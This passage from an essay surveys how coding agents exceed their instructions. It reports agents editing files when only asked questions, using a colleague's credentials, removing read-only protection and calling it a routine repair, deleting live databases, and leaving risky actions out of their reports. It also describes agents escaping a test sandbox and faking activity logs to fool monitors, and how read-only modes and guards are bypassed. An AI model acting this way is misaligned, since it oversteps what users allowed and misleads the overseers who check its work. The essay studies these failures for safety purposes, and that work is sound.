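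Drexler expected people to hand some decisions over to AI. In missile guidance or financial trading, competition would favor direct AI control because speed matters so much. Strategy is slower, and an AI that can make an excellent decision can also offer a person several excellent options. Senior decision-makers would therefore have little reason to give up their authority. He also conceded that advanced AI services would make dangerous general agents easier to build, and that someone would probably build them unless others actively prevented it.

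### Two pressures towards agency

In 2016 the pseudonymous writer Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argued that tools would lose to agents for two reasons. One is economic, because waiting for a person takes time. If a person accounts for a fraction h of the time a job takes, then speeding up everything else can make the job at most

1 / h

times faster. A trading firm whose human overseer accounts for half of the delay can never do better than double its speed. The limit is tighter in programming if an AI writes a fix in one minute and the programmer spends four minutes reading, pasting and testing it. An infinitely fast AI would cut the job from five minutes to four. Removing the programmer would cut it to one, without any improvement in the AI.

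Human involvement can make a system's decisions worse as well as slower. Gwern's example is advanced chess, in which human players use chess programs during the game. At first the humans chose most of the moves and used the programs to catch blunders. By about 2007, human errors, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games.

Gwern also argues that acting makes a system better at answering. A system that chooses which data to look at can learn from far fewer examples. Suppose that points between 0 and 1 are red below some unknown threshold and blue above it, and a system must locate the threshold to within a thousandth. If the points are chosen at random, it needs the colours of about a thousand. If it can choose each point, it needs only ten, because picking the midpoint of the remaining interval halves that interval each time, and 2¹⁰ = 1,024. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go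 program, gained in a similar way. It first learned to predict the moves of human players, and became superhuman only after playing against itself.

Gwern adds a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool, since an agent can always choose only to answer. The proof assumes that the agent learns when to hold back, but when Lim and Neo asked agents "why is this slow?", the agents sometimes did more than answer.

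The two arguments support giving a system different amounts of power. Many of the actions in the second argument take place inside the system, such as deciding which part of an input to study or how long to keep computing. Others, such as running an experiment, need some access to an environment. Neither kind requires permission to change anything the user cares about.

### What happened to coding tools

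Programming offers a fairly clean test of these predictions because its tools began as pure advisers.

| Date | Step | Who decides to run code |
|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | GitHub previews Copilot, which suggests the next lines as a programmer types | The programmer |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT, which explains and writes code in conversation | The programmer |
| July 2023 | OpenAI gives ChatGPT subscribers a version that can run Python | The model, in a sandbox |
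| March 2024 | Cognition announces Devin, which takes on whole programming tasks | The model, in its own workspace |
| February 2025 | Anthropic previews Claude Code, which works in the programmer's own files | The model, usually after the programmer approves |

By August 2026, as an earlier section described, a second model was making many of those approval decisions by default. Adoption lagged behind the releases. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey of developers, 84% used AI tools or planned to, but only about 31% used agents at work. That survey ran a few months after Claude Code's preview, so the share using agents is probably much higher now.

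Karnofsky was right that an AI system can work out what to do without also doing it. The same language model can explain a fix in a chat window or apply it through a coding agent, depending on the software around it. But this makes the power to act easy to add as well as to leave out, and his expectation that advisory tools would be the default has proved wrong in programming.

Gwern's economic argument held up better. Programmers using a chatbot would copy its code into their project, run it, and paste the error message back into the chat. Much of this work slowed them down without using their judgement, so letting software do it had an obvious benefit.

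Drexler was partly right. Roughly as he described, people still mostly decide strategy, such as what to build, while agents decide tactics, such as which command to run next. But he expected broad ability to come from coordinating many specialised systems, whereas a single language model can now translate, explain contracts and write code. Developers can therefore get much of a general agent's ability by attaching tools to a model they already have.

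This history doesn't show that good programming help requires an agent with access to the user's files. To separate the technical need from the commercial pressure, imagine giving the same model three levels of access:

1. It sees only what the programmer pastes into a chat.
2. It can read the project, edit a disposable copy and run tests there, then hand over a proposed change.
3. It can edit the project directly.

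Moving from the first level to the second should improve the answer, because the model can discover that its fix breaks something else. Moving from the second to the third mainly saves the programmer's time, though it can sometimes improve the answer too, since some faults appear only under real traffic or with real data. Gwern's argument about intelligence therefore mostly justifies the second level, and developers go on to the third because of the argument about speed.

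The losses that Davidovich and colleagues measured in restricted environments suggest that the second level also has a drawback. A careful user might accept it, but a company may find that harder if its rivals don't impose the same limits.

### Building an agent around a predictor

LawZero has had to respond to the same demand. In a podcast interview with Rob Wiblin in April 2026, Bengio acknowledged that people were asking for agents and said he should have explained better how a predictor without goals could help. In the short term, the predictor could check the actions of other companies' agents. The next step in his research is to build an agent from the predictor.

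An earlier section described a script that carries out a predictor's answers and asks again. Bengio's version puts the choice of action into the question. The surrounding software asks how likely it is that an action will achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, then uses the answers to decide what to do. In the notation used for the Scientist AI, the simplest rule would be to choose the action a that maximises

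Q(goal and safety | x, do(a)).

The combined system is an agent, and *AI Safety* treats such a combination as a new system that needs its own assurance, even if its developers have already checked the model inside.

The simplest rule, choosing the action most likely to achieve the goal without causing harm, would not be safe enough. For example, one action might have a 95% chance of achieving the goal and a 5% chance of causing harm, while another has an 80% chance of achieving it and a 0.1% chance of harm. If success and harm are independent, the first scores about 0.90 and the second about 0.80, so the system takes the riskier action. A separate limit on the chance of harm would prevent this. In *AI Safety*, the software therefore applies explicit safety criteria before it acts. If an action fails them, the software asks for more checks, seeks human approval or falls back on something safer.

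Bengio told Wiblin that a modified form of training would give the agent "the same kind of safety guarantees" as the predictor. Like the predictor's, these guarantees would cover only goals that nobody intended, and Bengio noted that someone could remove the guardrail. He also said that the theory paper he was about to release covered only the non-agentic version, and the bound in *Safety from Honesty* applies only to that version.

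Extending that bound to an agent is hard, even with the same mathematics, because an agent searches for actions with high scores. A predictor might wrongly rate one dangerous action in a thousand as safe and highly effective. When people simply ask it questions, these errors may rarely turn up. But an agent that uses it to compare 10,000 dangerous actions along with the safe ones should find about ten such errors, and will tend to choose those actions because they score so well. A guarantee for the agent would have to cover the errors a search can find as well as those that turn up in ordinary use.

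### When other organisations build agents

A perfectly safe oracle does not stop another organisation from building a dangerous agent. Karnofsky considered a version of this objection, in which competing teams choose agents to gain power quickly. He replied that a team willing to ignore ordinary caution would also ignore a theory of safe goals, so the remedy would be security measures that stop people from launching unsafe agents. This is a fair answer to the Singularity Institute, but it implies that building tools is not enough.

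Some safety researchers have therefore thought that an oracle should be used quickly. If a careful group had the only highly capable oracle for six months, it could use that time to ask how to make agents safe. Karnofsky likewise expected a tool to help so much with the problem of safe goals that it might make all earlier work unnecessary. This plan depends on having a lead and on being able to check the oracle's answers. A lead is hard to count on. LawZero had raised about $35 million by the time of the interview, and a frontier model built its way would cost billions.

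A developer doesn't need a lead over its competitors to use a trusted adviser as a guard, because the adviser can check agents that other companies built. Drexler thought that advisory and security services could arrive before dangerous general agents, which would give defenders time to prepare. Bengio's guardrail is a more immediate version of this idea.

*AI Safety* describes a case in which an Australian asked a personal AI agent whether it could move him up from fourth place on the waiting list for a gym class. The agent found that the booking system didn't check who was cancelling a reservation, and removed the person at the front of the queue. The user immediately asked it to undo this, but it couldn't. A predictor that examined the cancellation beforehand would have had a good chance of recognising the harm, since the request plainly affected someone else's booking.

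A guard can assess only the information it receives. *AI Safety* also describes a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked another company, Hugging Face. The agents developed ways to make an activity record show one command when they had run another, and about 7% of the agents that investigators examined had tried this on a small scale. An honest predictor reading those records would have assessed the wrong command. To assess the right one, the predictor would need to receive each command from the software that executes it, before the command runs.

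A guard also protects people only from agents whose operators install it. Bengio told Wiblin that the leading companies were too absorbed in short-term competition to consider a different approach, and Wiblin suggested that a company falling behind might be more willing to take a risk on one. Bengio's broader answer is a treaty under which countries would develop advanced AI safely, share its benefits and not use it to dominate others. Without a rule of this kind, a company could remove the guard to make its agents faster, as it did when it removed the programmer.

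## How often coding agents do more than they were asked

An AI system with access to a programmer's project may change files when asked only a question. Lim and Neo ran the closest test of whether a coding agent can stay an adviser, using a simulated user who asked only "how" and "why" questions. In 100 sessions per model, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, changed files in 31, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra in 6.

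### Asking only how and why

The simulated user was an AI model, called the auditor, that took over real sessions partway through. Lim and Neo chose 100 sessions, covering 41 projects, from SWE-Chat, a public collection of conversations between programmers and coding agents. The auditor added at most three exchanges to each session. It also invented the results of the agent's commands, so no real project changed. A judging model then looked only at what the agent did in the added exchanges.

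Lim and Neo continued real sessions because capable models often recognise an artificial test and behave differently in it. To check realism, they had a judge compare transcripts with genuine ones and pick the more realistic of each pair. The judge picked the continued sessions 42% of the time, the real sessions they came from 43% of the time, and scenarios that an auditor had invented from scratch 29% of the time. No model stated outright that someone was testing it in any of the 900 audits, which include two other conditions, although a model could suspect this without writing it down.

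In one session the user asked why the agent had chosen a particular way to handle failures, and whether that choice would create a duplicate task. Kimi K3 agreed with both criticisms, edited three files and added a change that nobody had mentioned. In another, the user asked whether there was a better way to organise some builds. Kimi K3 reasoned, "This is a question, but it might be inviting a solution", and edited the file.

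That guess has some basis, because the agent had written all of the code in every sampled session, and a user who has been accepting its edits may well ask "why is this slow?" hoping for a fix. The users were simulated, so nobody could ask them whether they minded. But the agent could have asked in one message whether the user wanted a fix, and a user who wanted only an explanation now has three edited files to review.

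Some of the edits were trivial. A human annotator rechecked ten audits without seeing the judge's verdicts and disagreed on three. In all three, the agent had edited only comments or documents, which the annotator had not thought worth counting. Lim and Neo kept the strict rule that any edit to any file counts. By the annotator's standard, only about 55% of the flagged sessions would count, which would lower the overall rate from about one session in six to one in ten, though ten audits are too few to make that estimate reliable. The strict rule seems right for judging whether a system stays in an advisory role, while the annotator's standard seems better suited to judging how much harm it does.

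In the other two conditions, an obstacle blocked a task the user had requested. In the first, the agent's login failed when it tried to submit work, and a colleague's valid login was in a nearby file. The models used the colleague's login in 1 to 6 sessions out of 100, and DeepSeek V4 Pro had the highest rate. These rates may be too low, because in some sessions the agent never came across the login. In the second, the agent needed to edit a file that someone had made read-only. The models got around the protection, or tried to, in 87 to 94 sessions out of 100. GPT-5.6 Terra, which had been the most restrained when users only asked questions, did so most often. In its highest-scoring case, it recognised the protection as deliberate, removed it, and described the step as a routine repair.

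An agent could reasonably mistake a read-only file for a fault in the setup, so Lim and Neo repeated this test with a written project rule that prohibited editing such files or changing their permissions. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra stopped this behavior completely. The judge still flagged Kimi K3 in 13 of 100 sessions, once after the model had restated the rule in its reasoning. For the first two models, the problem was mostly a wrong guess about what the user would allow, which a short instruction corrected.

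Few of the sessions were alarming. Sessions were scored from 1 to 10 for how far the agent exceeded its instructions and how much that mattered. Each model averaged between 1.4 and 1.5, and about seven sessions in ten received the lowest score. The results cover only three models, none of them Claude, and the sessions they continued had been started by Claude Code.

### What programmers object to in real sessions

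Programmers also complain that coding agents do more than they were asked. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) draws on logs that programmers chose to publish, covering 20,574 sessions from 1,639 projects between September 2024 and April 2026. Some sessions took place in code editors and others at the command line, where agents usually have wider access.

Tang and colleagues looked for episodes in which the programmer corrected the agent or objected to something it had done. A language model read each session as a whole and recorded possible episodes, 29,896 in total, with quotations as evidence. A second pass removed those that the quotations didn't support, often because the model had flagged something the programmer never complained about. Two experts checked 200 of the remaining 16,118 episodes and judged 93% of that sample to be genuine. The model then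 gave every episode one or more labels for what had gone wrong.

Overreach accounted for 10.20% of the episodes, or about 1,640, which is roughly one for every twelve or thirteen sessions. Tang and colleagues found two recurring patterns. Sometimes the agent expanded a narrow task into a broader one, for instance by adding infrastructure that nobody had requested. At other times it changed the code when the user had only asked a discussion question or requested an explanation. They don't say how common the second pattern was, but its appearance in ordinary work makes it harder to dismiss Lim and Neo's result as a product of their simulated users.

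The largest category, at 38.33%, was breaking a constraint that the programmer had stated. Adding this to the figure for overreach would be a mistake, because the category includes agents that did too little by continuing to ask for confirmation after the programmer had told them to stop. It also includes agents that did too much, such as one that turned a small change to a single database column into a full migration. Some of the clearest failures to stay an adviser probably fall in this category, since an agent that edits a file after someone has written "just explain, don't change anything" has broken a stated constraint.

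The damage was usually slight. In 90.50% of all episodes, the programmer lost only effort and some trust in the agent. Another 8.44% damaged the project or its surroundings in a way that was easy to reverse. Only 11 episodes (0.07%) did damage that was hard to reverse, and in most of those an agent crossed an explicit limit. One agent published a release without confirmation, and another rewrote a project's history and deleted unsaved work. The exact numbers are somewhat uncertain because the labelling model agreed with the experts on severity in only 64% of a test sample, its lowest agreement on any label.

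Programmers also prevented damage as they worked. Most logs have no record of whether anyone fixed the problem, but where there is one, the agent corrected itself without prompting only 3% of the time. In about 91% of cases it made the correction after the programmer objected, and in the rest the programmer took over. Tang and colleagues doubt that this level of supervision can continue as people leave agents to work for longer. The command-line sessions they studied support this concern. When an agent caused damage in those sessions, the damage affected something outside the project 7.8% of the time, compared with 1.6% in editors.

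From February 2025 to April 2026, the number of episodes per user message fell. Overreach also became a smaller share of episodes, while broken constraints and false reports of progress became a larger one. Better models probably explain some of the fall, but the shift to command-line sessions may also have contributed. Those sessions came mostly in the later months, and programmers objected only about 0.05 times per message in them, against 0.13 in editors. Fewer objections could mean that the agents behaved better or that fewer people were watching. When Tang and colleagues analysed editors and the command line separately, the shares mostly changed in the same directions, although the decline in overreach at the command line was too small to rule out chance.

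All these figures count only the overreach that programmers complained about, so they leave out anything a programmer didn't notice, didn't mind, or undid without saying so.

### Two deleted databases

In rare cases, an agent that does more than it was asked causes severe damage. In July 2025, an agent made by Replit, a programming platform, deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything. It destroyed 1,206 records about executives and at least 1,196 about companies. The case is in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI, and Qu, Liu and colleagues (2026) drew on it when they designed the tests in *SNARE*.

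In 2026 an agent in the code editor Cursor, running one of Anthropic's Claude models, erased the live database of the company PocketOS during a migration. Qu and colleagues report that the backups were on the same storage volume and were deleted too. The agent had not asked anyone to confirm the deletion, which took nine seconds, according to Tom's Hardware.

In the Replit case, the agent violated a code freeze as well as doing more than it was asked. In the PocketOS case, a good part of the harm came from where the company kept its backups, and a tired engineer with the same access could have done the same thing. Neither company had an effective check before the deletion. Most programmers in the logs watched the agent and objected to its mistakes, but a programmer who does this can't do much about a mistake that takes nine seconds.

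### Tests designed to tempt an agent

In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu and colleagues built a benchmark of 500 tasks to compare tools under the same conditions. Each task has an ordinary request, a folder of files, and a set of traps, which are automatic tests for specific operations that count as overeager under their definition. In the folder-tidying example, deleting the only copy of the database credentials sets off a trap.

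The researchers checked each task before using it by running three scripts that imitated a cautious, a moderate and an overeager agent. They kept the task only if the overeager script set off traps that the cautious one avoided, and if an agent could finish the work without setting off any. This makes the tasks useful for telling agents apart, but it also means that every task contains a temptation, which ordinary programming tasks may not.

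The first experiment used a separate set of 76 tasks, each written with and without a paragraph stating what the user consented to. Claude Code running GLM-4.6 overreached in 0.0% of tasks with the paragraph and 17.1% without it. Without the paragraph, the rate rose from 3.9% to 15.8% with Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and from 3.9% to 21.1% with MiniMax M2.7. A benchmark that spells out the permitted scope therefore measures whether an agent can follow stated limits, but provides little evidence of whether it can work out those limits for itself.

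The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. In the 500-task benchmark, where the style of the request and the contents of the folder also varied, stating the scope changed GLM-4.6's rate by only 2.6 percentage points. Results on the smaller set also varied between runs. Without the paragraph, MiniMax M2.7's rate was 21.1% in one run and 6.6% in a repeat.

In their main experiment of about 7,500 runs, Qu and colleagues compared four tools with their permission checks off. Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI usually proceed without asking, and their rates of going beyond the request ranged from 5.4% to 27.7%, depending on the model. OpenHands asks before it continues, and its rates ranged from 0.2% to 4.5%. With Sonnet 4.6, the rate was 27.7% in Claude Code and 1.1% in OpenHands. OpenHands also completed a slightly higher share of tasks than the others,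 though its figures exclude runs that timed out.

*SNARE*, a later paper by many of the same researchers, retested the same four tools, and OpenHands did worst. The earlier evidence that a tool can prevent overreach by asking is therefore weaker than it looks.

*SNARE* reports 10,000 runs, 500 for each combination of four tools and five models. The agent overreached in 19.51% of them, with rates from 4.8% for Gemini CLI running GPT-5.3-Codex to 57.2% for OpenHands running GLM-5. Unlike the earlier method, this one used a sampling program that steered each agent towards the kinds of task on which it had already overreached, and that added small pressures to the requests and files. The scoring was also stricter, because an agent failed if it set off a trap or if it added or removed any file that the task hadn't called for.

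Three models, Sonnet, GLM and MiniMax, ran in all four tools in both experiments, though the versions of GLM and MiniMax differed. Averaging over those three gives these rates of overreach for each tool:

| Tool | *Overeager Coding Agents* (%) | *SNARE* (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 17.4 | 16.9 |
| Codex CLI | 8.5 | 16.1 |
| Gemini CLI | 11.2 | 10.9 |
| OpenHands | 1.9 | 44.3 |

Nearly all of the increase comes from OpenHands. The sampler steered all four tools towards overreach, so that alone doesn't easily explain why OpenHands changed so much more than the others. The stricter scoring may be responsible. If OpenHands tends to leave extra working files behind, for example, it would fail the new test without having done anything a user would mind. Checking this guess would require rescoring the *SNARE* runs under the old rules. Until then, the low rates for OpenHands in the first experiment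 are weak evidence that asking prevents overreach.

Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Meltdowns*, gave agents simple jobs, such as summarising a file or fetching a web page, and simulated ordinary faults, like a missing file or a page that wouldn't load. In 1,297 of the 2,000 runs with a fault (64.9%), agents did something the researchers rated as a medium or high risk to safety, security or privacy. Agents searched through unrelated files, weakened security settings or emailed people nobody had told them to contact. In half of these runs, the agent didn't mention the behavior in its report to the user.

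In one trial run, an agent was supposed to fetch a text file from a researcher's website, but the file didn't exist. A person would most likely have said so and stopped, but the agent searched the researcher's public code for other text files and read them all. One contained safety-test questions that included requests for help with a bioweapon. OpenAI's systems blocked the account and reported it, and the matter eventually reached campus security.

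### What each rate counts

It would be tempting to average these results into a single rate of overreach. But they have different denominators, and they count different things.

| Source | What counts | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lim and Neo | Any file change while answering questions | Continued sessions | 6–31% |
| Tang and colleagues | Overreach that a programmer objected to | All episodes of objection | 10.2% |
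| *Overeager Coding Agents* | Setting off a trap | Runs on tasks with a temptation | 0.2–27.7% |
| *SNARE* | Setting off a trap, or any unexpected file added or removed | Runs steered towards failure | 4.8–57.2% |
| Jha and colleagues | Risky behavior, including false reports | Runs with a simulated fault | 64.9% |

Tang and colleagues report overreach as a share of the episodes in which agents made mistakes, whereas the other figures are rates per task. Their figure would rise to 100% if agents stopped making every other kind of mistake, even if overreach became no more common. *SNARE* reports an elicitation rate, which is how often its method could bring the behavior out, and expects this to be higher than the rate in ordinary work.

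The same event can also count in one row and not in another. Suppose a programmer asks why a function is slow, and the agent adds a comment to the file explaining the repeated reads. Lim and Neo would count that. Tang and colleagues would count it only if the programmer complained. *SNARE*'s rule about files wouldn't apply, because the number of files stays the same, but it would if the agent saved its explanation as a new document instead.

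The automatic scoring adds some error. When people rechecked 50 runs from *Overeager Coding Agents*, they judged about a quarter of the runs flagged by the traps to be false positives, all in one category of task. They found no overreach that the traps had missed, but the traps can only detect kinds of overreach that someone anticipated.

None of these sources shows how often an agent will overreach on a particular company's own work, which is what a company deciding whether to use one would most like to know. Lim and Neo come closest for questions, because they started with real sessions. For tasks an agent is supposed to carry out, the reported rates vary so widely that a company would do better to test its own combination of tool and model.

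### What developers report about their own models

AI companies have better data because they can monitor how their own staff use a model. They publish some of this data in system cards, documents released with a new model that describe how it performed in safety tests. Lim and Neo report that OpenAI found cases in which GPT-5.6 Sol "went beyond the user's authorization to keep a task running". In one case, a user asked it only to keep a job alive, and it copied access credentials to another machine to restart the job. Moonshot warned that Kimi K3 could be excessively proactive when it met small problems or unclear requests, which fits its high rate in the test with only questions.

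Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the predecessors of its current 5.2 models, rates Mythos 5 as better aligned than other developers' models but reports that it still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions. Lim and Neo quote the same card on rare attempts to get around restrictions in pursuit of a user's goal. The problem therefore persists even in some of the most capable models available.

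OpenAI's recent models have not improved steadily either. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra reports that, in realistic workplace tests, the model was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions such as making unauthorised transactions or losing data. But according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), the Wall Street Journal reported on September 28 that OpenAI had cancelled the October release of the planned successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its own researchers raised safety concerns. OpenAI had expected to offer the model in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding agent.

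OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It had also gone beyond what users asked without checking back with them. OpenAI released another model in the series, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

A company has a strong commercial reason not to exaggerate a fault that leads it to give up a planned release, so OpenAI's decision is better evidence than a reassuring paragraph in a system card. It also shows that OpenAI's tests can detect the behavior before release, at least when it is common enough. But outside researchers can't see the private traffic that companies monitor, and a problem that occurs once in 10,000 sessions could go undetected in a fairly large internal test and still happen every day after release.

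### Why agents go too far

One explanation is that people make ambiguous requests. "Can we fix this?" can be a question about whether a fix is possible or an instruction to make one. When researchers added a sentence or a paragraph about what was allowed, overreach fell and in some cases stopped, which supports this explanation. Tang and colleagues also found that 39% of the overreach episodes they studied involved the agent misreading what the programmer wanted.

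Ambiguity can't explain every case, since Kimi K3 sometimes ignored a rule that it had just restated. It also doesn't explain why agents are so much readier to act on an unclear request than to ask about it. The logs reveal little about the reason. Tang and colleagues attribute 67% of overreach to "scope overreach", but they define this as expanding the scope beyond the request, which describes the behavior without explaining it.

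Training may explain the preference for acting. Developers often train coding agents by giving them tasks and rewarding them when the finished program passes its tests. Suppose that an agent scores 1 for making a change the user wanted, loses c for making one the user didn't want, and scores 0 for only answering. If p is the probability that the user wants the change, the agent does better by making it whenever

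p > c / (1 + c).

Let c be the harm from an unwanted change divided by the benefit of a wanted one. If c is 1, the agent should act only when the user is more likely than not to want the change. If c is 4, it should be at least 80% sure. But a test suite usually checks only whether the program works, not whether anyone asked for the change. Then c is 0, and any chance that the user wants the change is enough. An agent trained this way would learn to treat "why is this slow?" as a request for a fix.

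This account is plausible, and people with very different evidence have reached it. Moonshot suspected that training on long tasks had made Kimi K3 too proactive. Jha and colleagues concluded that agents seem optimised for completing tasks, with too few limits on how they recover from errors, and found that having a model reason for longer didn't make risky behavior rarer. Tang and colleagues suggest that rewarding correct code would explain why coding mistakes became a smaller share of complaints while broken constraints became a larger one. All of this evidence is indirect. A direct test would train the same model with and without a penalty for unrequested changes and compare the results. None of these researchers ran such a test, and outsiders would find it hard to run one on a leading model.

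The design of the coding tool also affects how often agents overreach. Besides a model, a tool includes standing instructions, a set of permitted operations, and rules about when to hand control back to the user. Depending on the tool, Sonnet 4.6 overreached at rates from 1.1% to 27.7% in the first benchmark and from 11.0% to 42.8% in *SNARE*. *SNARE* attributes 56% of the variation that its statistical model explained to the tool and 21% to the language model, with the rest due to particular combinations of the two.

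That split is weak evidence. OpenHands accounts for most of the difference between tools, and it went from best to worst between the two experiments. In *SNARE*, average rates for the other three tools range only from 11% to 16%, while averages for the five models across all four tools range from 10% to 26%. OpenHands also accounts for part of the spread between models, so it seems that both the tool and the model matter and that nobody has yet separated their effects well.

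The three explanations also depend on one another. A penalty in training would matter less if users always said exactly what they wanted, and a vague request does no harm in a tool that can't write to the project. A company that buys its model from someone else can't retrain it and can only partly control how its programmers phrase their questions, but the company can choose the tool and what the tool permits.

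## Read-only modes and written rules in coding tools

Many coding tools let programmers turn an agent back into an adviser for part of a session. In an ask mode, the agent answers questions about a project but can't change it. In a plan mode, the agent reads the project, asks the user questions and proposes a plan, then starts editing only after the user approves. An ask mode is therefore closer to an oracle, while a plan mode only delays the agent's actions so that the user can review them first.

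Read-only modes remove the main difficulty in judging whether an agent has overreached, which is working out what a request implicitly authorised. A user who turns one on authorises no changes, so the software only has to check whether an operation would change anything.

### How tools stop an edit

Suppose a programmer using a coding tool in read-only mode asks why a function is slow, and the model tries to rewrite it. Whether the edit goes through depends on how the tool's developers built the mode.

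The simplest method is to tell the model not to edit. Ronacher (2025), in *What Actually Is Claude Code's Plan Mode?*, found that Claude Code worked this way in December 2025. Turning on plan mode added a fairly short prompt that forbade edits and was worded to override all other instructions, and the software repeatedly reminded the model during the session. The editing tool stayed available, although Ronacher had expected the tools to become read-only. This was partly because the model used it to write the plan, which was an ordinary text file. Ronacher found no other enforcement. If the model had tried to rewrite the slow function, only the session's ordinary permission settings could have stopped it, and many users, including Ronacher, had switched those off.

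Another method is to take the editing tools away. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes OpenDev, an open-source coding agent that gives the model only reading tools while it plans. The software sends the model a list of available tools, and the editing tool isn't on it. The model can describe a faster version of the function but can't make the edit. If it tries to call the editing tool anyway, perhaps because it edited files earlier in the session, the software has no such tool to run.

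Some products keep the editing tool but limit where it works. According to Google's *Plan Mode*, the model in Gemini CLI can write only to Markdown files (a simple text format) in a folder reserved for plans, so it can't edit the slow function. Claude Code has become stricter since Ronacher examined it. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, it now blocks edits until the user approves a plan, unless the user started the session with the option to bypass permission checks. Ronacher's description may still be roughly right for sessions started that way.

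In the strictest method, the operating system blocks writes. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes how Codex does this with Apple's Seatbelt on a Mac and, on Linux, with a sandboxing program and a kernel feature that together restrict which files a process can reach and what it can ask the system to do. The model can still try to write a new version of the function, but the write fails and the model receives an error. Users can let Codex ask for permission to go further or turn off such requests, which leaves it able only to read.

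The difference between the methods is clearest when the model tries to make its change by running a script:

| How the mode stops edits | The model requests an edit | The model runs a script that would make the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | Succeeds if permissions allow | Succeeds if permissions allow |
| Editing tools removed | Fails, because there is no tool to run | May succeed if the model still has a command line |
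| Editing tools limited to plan files | Fails, because the function is not in a plan file | May succeed if the model still has a command line |
| Operating system refuses writes | Fails | Fails |

### Changing files without an editing tool

An agent without an editing tool can still change a project if it has a command line, because a command line can start almost any program and many programs write files. These changes can be unintended, since running a project's tests often creates new files, and some programs that check the layout of code also rewrite it. Anthropic warns that its rules for protecting particular files cover Claude Code's own file tools and the common file commands it recognises, but not a script that opens the files itself. To block such scripts, it recommends a sandbox enforced by the operating system. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, the Codex sandbox also restricts any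 program the agent starts, such as a test runner.

No software can work out, for every possible command, whether running it would change a file, much as no software can check perfectly for harm. An operating system doesn't need to predict this, because it can refuse each write when the program attempts it. A coding tool that judges commands by their text has to allow a short list known to be harmless and treat all others as potentially harmful. Posit's *Ask Mode* describes a data analysis assistant that takes this approach. The assistant can run commands that list or display files, but the software refuses all others without offering the user a prompt to approve them. It also can't run R or Python code. Gemini CLI's plan mode offers no general command line by default, though users can allow particular commands.

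These restrictions make the adviser worse at answering some questions. An agent that can't run code can find repeated reads in a slow function, but it can't time the function, so it may miss that most of the delay comes from a database. Letting the agent work in a disposable copy of the project, as an earlier section suggested, would solve this, and would probably be more useful than a strict read-only mode for questions about speed. But it would take more work to set up, and the copy would need its own limits on network access.

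Blocking an agent from writing files on the programmer's computer doesn't prevent it from making changes elsewhere. Coding agents often connect to outside services, such as a database or a list of known bugs, through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to give models extra tools. If the agent changes a record in an online database, the database's own server writes the change, so the block doesn't apply. Posit's ask mode switches off all MCP tools, and Gemini CLI's plan mode allows only those that read. According to *What is Plan mode?*, the plan mode in Continue, another coding assistant, removes terminal commands but leaves all MCP tools available. An agent in this read-only mode could therefore still have a tool that can alter a live database.

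Developers can ask the makers of outside tools to label them, and Codex always requests approval before using one labeled "destructive." This helps prevent mistakes, but only if the tool's maker chose the right label.

### Leaving the mode

A read-only mode does little to restrict an agent that can leave it on its own. Posit lets only the user enter or leave ask mode. In Claude Code and Gemini CLI, the model can signal that its plan is ready, and plan mode ends when the user approves the plan.

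When a script runs Gemini CLI with nobody present, the software automatically approves the agent's exit from plan mode and switches to "YOLO mode", in which the agent acts without asking. Google's example prompt for such a run is "Analyze telemetry and suggest improvements". Anyone who wrote that would expect a list of suggestions, but if the agent decides to leave plan mode and carry them out, no approval step will stop it. This is hard to reconcile with *Plan mode is now available in Gemini CLI*, in which Kipruto, Wotherspoon and Lyalin (2026) told users that the agent could propose solutions "without risk of eager code changes". Posit's rule is much better suited to someone who wants only advice.

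Users of other tools have complained about edits made in plan mode. One user of Copilot CLI, GitHub's command-line assistant, asked it to check whether an application's logs were reaching a logging service and to explain what needed doing. By the user's account, the agent found a real bug, left plan mode without mentioning it, and changed the code. The fix was correct, but it reached the project's main branch before the user noticed. Another Copilot CLI user responded to a proposed plan by telling the agent to implement the feature, and it did so immediately, although its instructions were to suggest leaving plan mode first. That is a weaker example of overreach, since the user had asked for the feature.

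In the Cursor code editor forum thread *Better access management when agent in different mode*, Arya_Bhatt wrote that the model could be "convinced" to write files in plan mode, and asked for limits that didn't depend on instructions to the model. Someone replied that plan mode should now edit only Markdown files. Each of these reports describes one person's experience, and nobody counted the sessions in which plan mode worked properly, so the reports show that such edits can happen but not how often.

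A restriction can also prevent the agent from giving advice. In *Agent doesn't know it lacks Edit access*, a bug report from July 2025, a Cursor user described asking Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to make some edits, switching to ask mode and then asking a question. The model tried to change files and often failed to answer. The user attributed this to the model not recognising that it could no longer edit. This too is a single account, and the model is now old, but the explanation is plausible because the earlier conversation included the model's successful edits.

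The agents that Davidovich and colleagues tested in restricted environments also learned what they couldn't do only when an action was blocked, so they used more resources on each task. A good read-only mode should therefore tell the model about the restriction as well as enforce it. The model can then propose a fix in its answer instead of attempting an edit that will fail.

### What programmers write in rules files

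Programmers can also state an agent's role in a rules file, a document kept with the project that the coding tool passes to the model. Claude Code reads one called CLAUDE.md, and several other agents read AGENTS.md. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) explains that Claude Code puts the file near the start of the conversation, with an instruction to follow it exactly. The model sees the project's code only when the agent opens a file.

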